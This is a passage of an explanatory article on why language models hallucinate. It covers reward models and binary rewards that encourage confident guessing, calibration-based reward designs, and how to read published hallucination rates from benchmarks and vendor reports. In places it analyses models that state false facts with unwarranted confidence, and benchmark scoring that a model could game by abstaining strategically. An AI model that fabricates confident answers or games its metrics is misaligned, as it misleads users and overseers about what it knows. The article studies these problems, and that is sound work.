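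Their own data suggest that those people have a lot of freedom. All four companies in the Nature experiment compete on much the same leaderboards. Yet when the questions didn't mention scoring, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 on about a third. OpenAI itself released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA and scored slightly lower on accuracy than its predecessor. (Three of the four researchers work or used to work for OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that puts the blame on tests the whole industry uses.)

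Human preferences affect training more directly, because the reward models that score an assistant's answers are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay that provides no new data, argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that hedges, and that models learn to produce whatever looks like knowledge.

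*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the answers that raters had chosen and rejected. Raters disliked expressions of doubt, but they weren't drawn to emphatic language either, since expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the rejected answers. A reward model showed the same pattern, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones even less. Hallucinations are usually plain statements, such as "Visitors to Wakanda need a 30-day visa." Adding "I think" to that sentence would probably have lowered its score.

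Reward models may also exaggerate what people prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, and suggested this as a cause of overconfidence after post-training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and people often disagreed when choosing between answers that differed in a superficial feature such as length. It traced the models' biases to quirks in their training data. Retraining on corrected pairs reduced the disagreement by only 6.9% on average. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), overconfidence is still a problem in state-of-the-art reward models.

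For mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer, developers often replace raters with an automatic reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues criticise benchmarks for the same scoring, but here the score changes the model's parameters, so training directly reinforces guessing.

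Rewards used in training, whether from raters or automatic checks, are therefore probably the more immediate cause of guessing. Leaderboards help explain why developers haven't corrected those rewards. Kalai and colleagues compare abstention with a verbal tic. If a model starts too many replies with "Certainly", developers can train it to stop without affecting any other score, but training it to abstain lowers its accuracy on most of the tests they publish. Measuring the effect of leaderboards directly would be very hard, since a company would have to develop the same model twice, once without looking at leaderboards.

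### Rewarding calibrated answers

The effect of changing the reward is much easier to test. The simplest change is to give a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind. TruthRL sets L to 1, so the model should learn to answer when it is more than 50% sure. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of L, which is impractical if different users need different thresholds.

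Another approach has the model state its confidence along with its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for being right with the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts:

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance:

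| Stated confidence | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 100% | −0.40 |

This reward still gives the model a reason to look for the right answer. An absurd answer stated with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but earn 0, while the best available answer, reported with honest confidence, earns p².

Training with this reward, R, is like training for every wrong-answer penalty at once. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model states its confidence, and a program replaces the answer with an abstention whenever the confidence is below a chosen threshold. Scoring the result with the partial-credit rule and averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives (1 + R)/2.

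*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that two recently proposed rewards don't necessarily make honest confidence the best policy. One of them uses the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without the smoothing, it could reward overconfidence. If the model lost |q − c| points on each answer, one that was right 60% of the time would lose 0.48 points on average by stating 60% but only 0.40 by stating 100%.

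Having a model state its confidence also doesn't stop it from making things up. Since p² is never negative, a model trained with R never gains by withholding an answer. It could give Wakanda's GDP as "$1.2 trillion" with 1% confidence, and someone would still have to decide whether to show the figure to the user. Kalai and colleagues note that a model whose answers are all wrong has no calibration error if it gives each of them 0% confidence. They also note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

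*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* avoids this step by training a single model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. The researchers report that the model largely keeps its general abilities and that its calibration is competitive with that of other methods. If other groups confirm this, developers won't have to choose between a model that is always cautious and one that always guesses.

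Penalties can also make a model abstain too much. In a common training method, which TruthRL uses, the model attempts each question several times and learns from the differences between the rewards. If the model abstains every time, all the rewards are zero and it learns nothing from that question, even if it could have answered it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a fix for this kind of collapse.

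These methods mostly rely on questions with a known answer, so a program can check the model's answer. They fit a question about Wakanda's visa rules less well. If "I don't know" scores higher than a made-up rule, the model should stop inventing rules, but this scoring doesn't teach it to explain that Wakanda is fictional. To teach this, developers would have to include questions with false premises in the training data and count the correction as the right answer.

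## How often current systems fabricate

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from below 1% to above 80%. Much of that variation arises because testers count different things and divide by different totals, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

### What the 86% measures

One of the high figures is the 86% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines the rate as

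hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The 86% is a share of only the questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), the model answered 57% of the questions correctly, the best result at the time. It therefore gave a wrong answer to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all the questions.

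The test's net score confirms this. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point per error. GPT-5.5's net score was 20, which equals 57 − 37.

The same relationship gives the accuracy of models for which only the net score and the hallucination rate are known. If n is the net score and h the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, then the share of right answers is (n + h)/(1 + h). For the three leading models in April 2026, this gives:

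| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 0.40 |

GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly but almost never declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest hallucination rate of the three, though Gemini made slightly fewer errors per correct answer.

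The rate is easy to misread. GPT-5.5 gives 0.65 false answers for every correct one, but Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* puts the figure at 1.51 because it divides 86% by 57%, two percentages with different denominators. The article also gives the other two models an accuracy of about 57%, which is their score on a broader index. GPT-5.5's ratio of false to correct answers is about 1.5 times Claude's, but these errors make it look 2.4 times as high.

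### Why the rate can rise when a model improves

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 errors out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. A newer version correctly answers 20 of the questions the first one skipped and is otherwise the same. It still makes 10 errors, but its hallucination rate rises to 10/30, or 33%.

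A model with almost no knowledge can also get a very low rate by declining to answer, and a program that always output "I don't know" would score 0%. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters.

The rate is still useful because it measures what a model does when it can't give the right answer. How often a user will see a false answer also depends on how much the model knows.

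### The models of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* names the top three models on each measure. The first and third rows below are calculated from its figures. Where Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon is not in the top three, the table gives a limit inferred from that absence.

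| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most 48% | 2–4% | at least 50% | 4% |

These figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded, but the models clearly behave very differently when they don't know something. Claude Fable 5.1 gets about nine more questions right per hundred than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gets about 17 more wrong. Argon has the lowest rate on the list, and it avoids errors partly by leaving at least half of the questions without a full answer.

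GPT-6 Astra isn't in any of the October top threes. On the older version of the test, its net score of 44 was the highest in September. Its accuracy was no higher than 65%, so it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions.

Net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models got more questions right than wrong. The best score had reached 33 by April 2026, and Astra has since scored 44. Better abstention accounts for only part of this progress. Artificial Analysis attributes most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to knowledge.

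Extra reasoning has had little effect at the top settings. On the older version, moving from "high" to "xhigh", the next setting up, changed Astra's score from 44 to 43 and GPT-5.5's accuracy from 56% to 57%. This fits Li's argument that a model can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning.

Differences this small may also be due to chance. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt at each question in the new version. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy of around 50% has a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points. The margin for a hallucination rate can be wider. Fable's rate, for example, is based on only the 960 or so questions it didn't get right.

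Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained models on the answers, but there is little sign of this so far. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### A leaderboard that pays for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues found that most of the influential benchmarks they checked in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis now gives some in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 of the 100 points, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5:

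points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

By this formula, a program that always output "I don't know" would get 5 points, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4 and Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3, even though Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable. Guessing can also lower the score. At Carbon's current level, answering another question would be expected to raise its score only if the answer had more than about a 58% chance of being right.

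But the denominator gives a model like Fable odd incentives. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it currently skips, it would gain 0.1 points for accuracy but lose about 0.1 for its higher hallucination rate. If it instead abstained on 1% of the questions that it now gets wrong, it would gain about 0.16 points. Dividing wrong answers by all questions would avoid this problem, because new correct answers would no longer raise the hallucination rate.

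### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that these figures changed within hours of the post's publication on 3 September. By 5:20 that afternoon, the post gave 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol, but the original figures were back the next day.

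The change matters because the first pair of numbers implies that Astra cut the rate by about 66%, and the second by 79%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. That much noise is small compared with a score of 60%, but it is about as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate.

It is also unclear what the 4.2% is a percentage of. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without those details, nobody can compare the figure with Astra's results on AA-Omniscience. It could still help compare Astra with Sol if OpenAI tested both the same way.

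OpenAI has been clearer about the denominator for some earlier models. AIgazine, a news site, summarises two measures from the GPT-5.2 system card, based on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI model with web access graded the answers:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
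| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The second column is higher because a response contains many claims and is counted if it has even one major error. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 5.5% of responses with seven claims would contain an error, and about 15% of those with 20 claims would. The measured 5.8% could mean that responses were short, that errors tended to occur together, or that many wrong claims were too minor to count.

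How much progress there seems to be also depends on the measure and the model used for comparison. AIgazine reports that hallucinations fell by 30 to 40%. The fall was 47% per claim and 34% per response compared with GPT-5.1, but only 27% and 21% compared with GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 hallucinated more than the model it replaced.

The share of responses with a major error is probably the most informative of these numbers for someone using a chatbot. But the company measured it itself, and an AI grader can miss errors or mark true claims as false.

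### When the model has the documents

Models answer AA-Omniscience questions without tools such as web search. A chatbot with search should do better on many of the same questions because it can look up answers it hasn't stored. How much better it does would depend on whether the search finds the right page and whether the model reports it correctly.

Another test covers the second of these steps. Artificial Analysis built Harvey LAB-AA with Harvey, a legal AI company. A model gets the documents for a legal task, such as summarising a deposition, and has to write the finished work without internet access. The test has 120 tasks in 24 areas of law. Since version 1.1, it has checked the finished work for three kinds of hallucination:

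- statements that contradict the documents
- content attributed to a document that doesn't contain it
- specific claims about the case with no basis anywhere in the documents

One AI judge lists possible hallucinations and quotes the evidence, and a second tries to dismiss each one. If any serious hallucination remains, the model gets no credit for that task in the main score. Artificial Analysis explains that in Harvey's studies, hallucinations were a main reason human experts preferred one thorough answer over another.

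The test's average number of hallucinations per task excludes tasks that the model abandoned or failed to finish. A model that gives up on the hardest tasks could therefore look more reliable on this measure, although it would lose credit for those tasks in the main score. The second judge also tends to dismiss doubtful cases, so the count is more likely to be too low than too high.

The test measures whether the model is faithful to the documents it was given, not whether everything it writes is true. It doesn't check citations to case law or statutes, so a made-up precedent wouldn't count as a hallucination, even though it is one of the most damaging things a model could put in a legal document.

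Web search can also fail because the documents it retrieves may be wrong, as with the AI summary of *Encanto 2*. Search can supply a missing fact, but the model still has to determine whether its source describes the real world.

### From test scores to everyday use

An 86% hallucination rate doesn't mean 86% of a chatbot's ordinary answers are false. Even the 37% figure comes from a test of specialised knowledge, which people may rarely need for help with an email or a summary. Live in the Future makes this point too. OpenAI's prompts are closer to normal use, but an average over normal use hides how much the risk varies. Someone who mostly asks about obscure subjects should expect more errors than someone who asks about capital cities.

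The AA-Omniscience questions come from authoritative sources, so they should all have real answers. They therefore provide little evidence about how models handle a question with a false premise, such as which visa a tourist needs for Wakanda. A model could do well on the test by recalling facts and abstaining when unsure, yet still accept that Wakanda is a real country.

Estimates of the damage are even less useful for measuring how often models hallucinate. Live in the Future repeats an estimate by the company Suprmind that hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion in 2024, but acknowledges that the total relies on self-reported losses and that nobody has independently audited it. It also cites Suprmind's finding that 47% of executives had made major decisions using unverified AI content. Unverified content may be true, and neither figure comes with a count of the answers people relied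 on without any problem.
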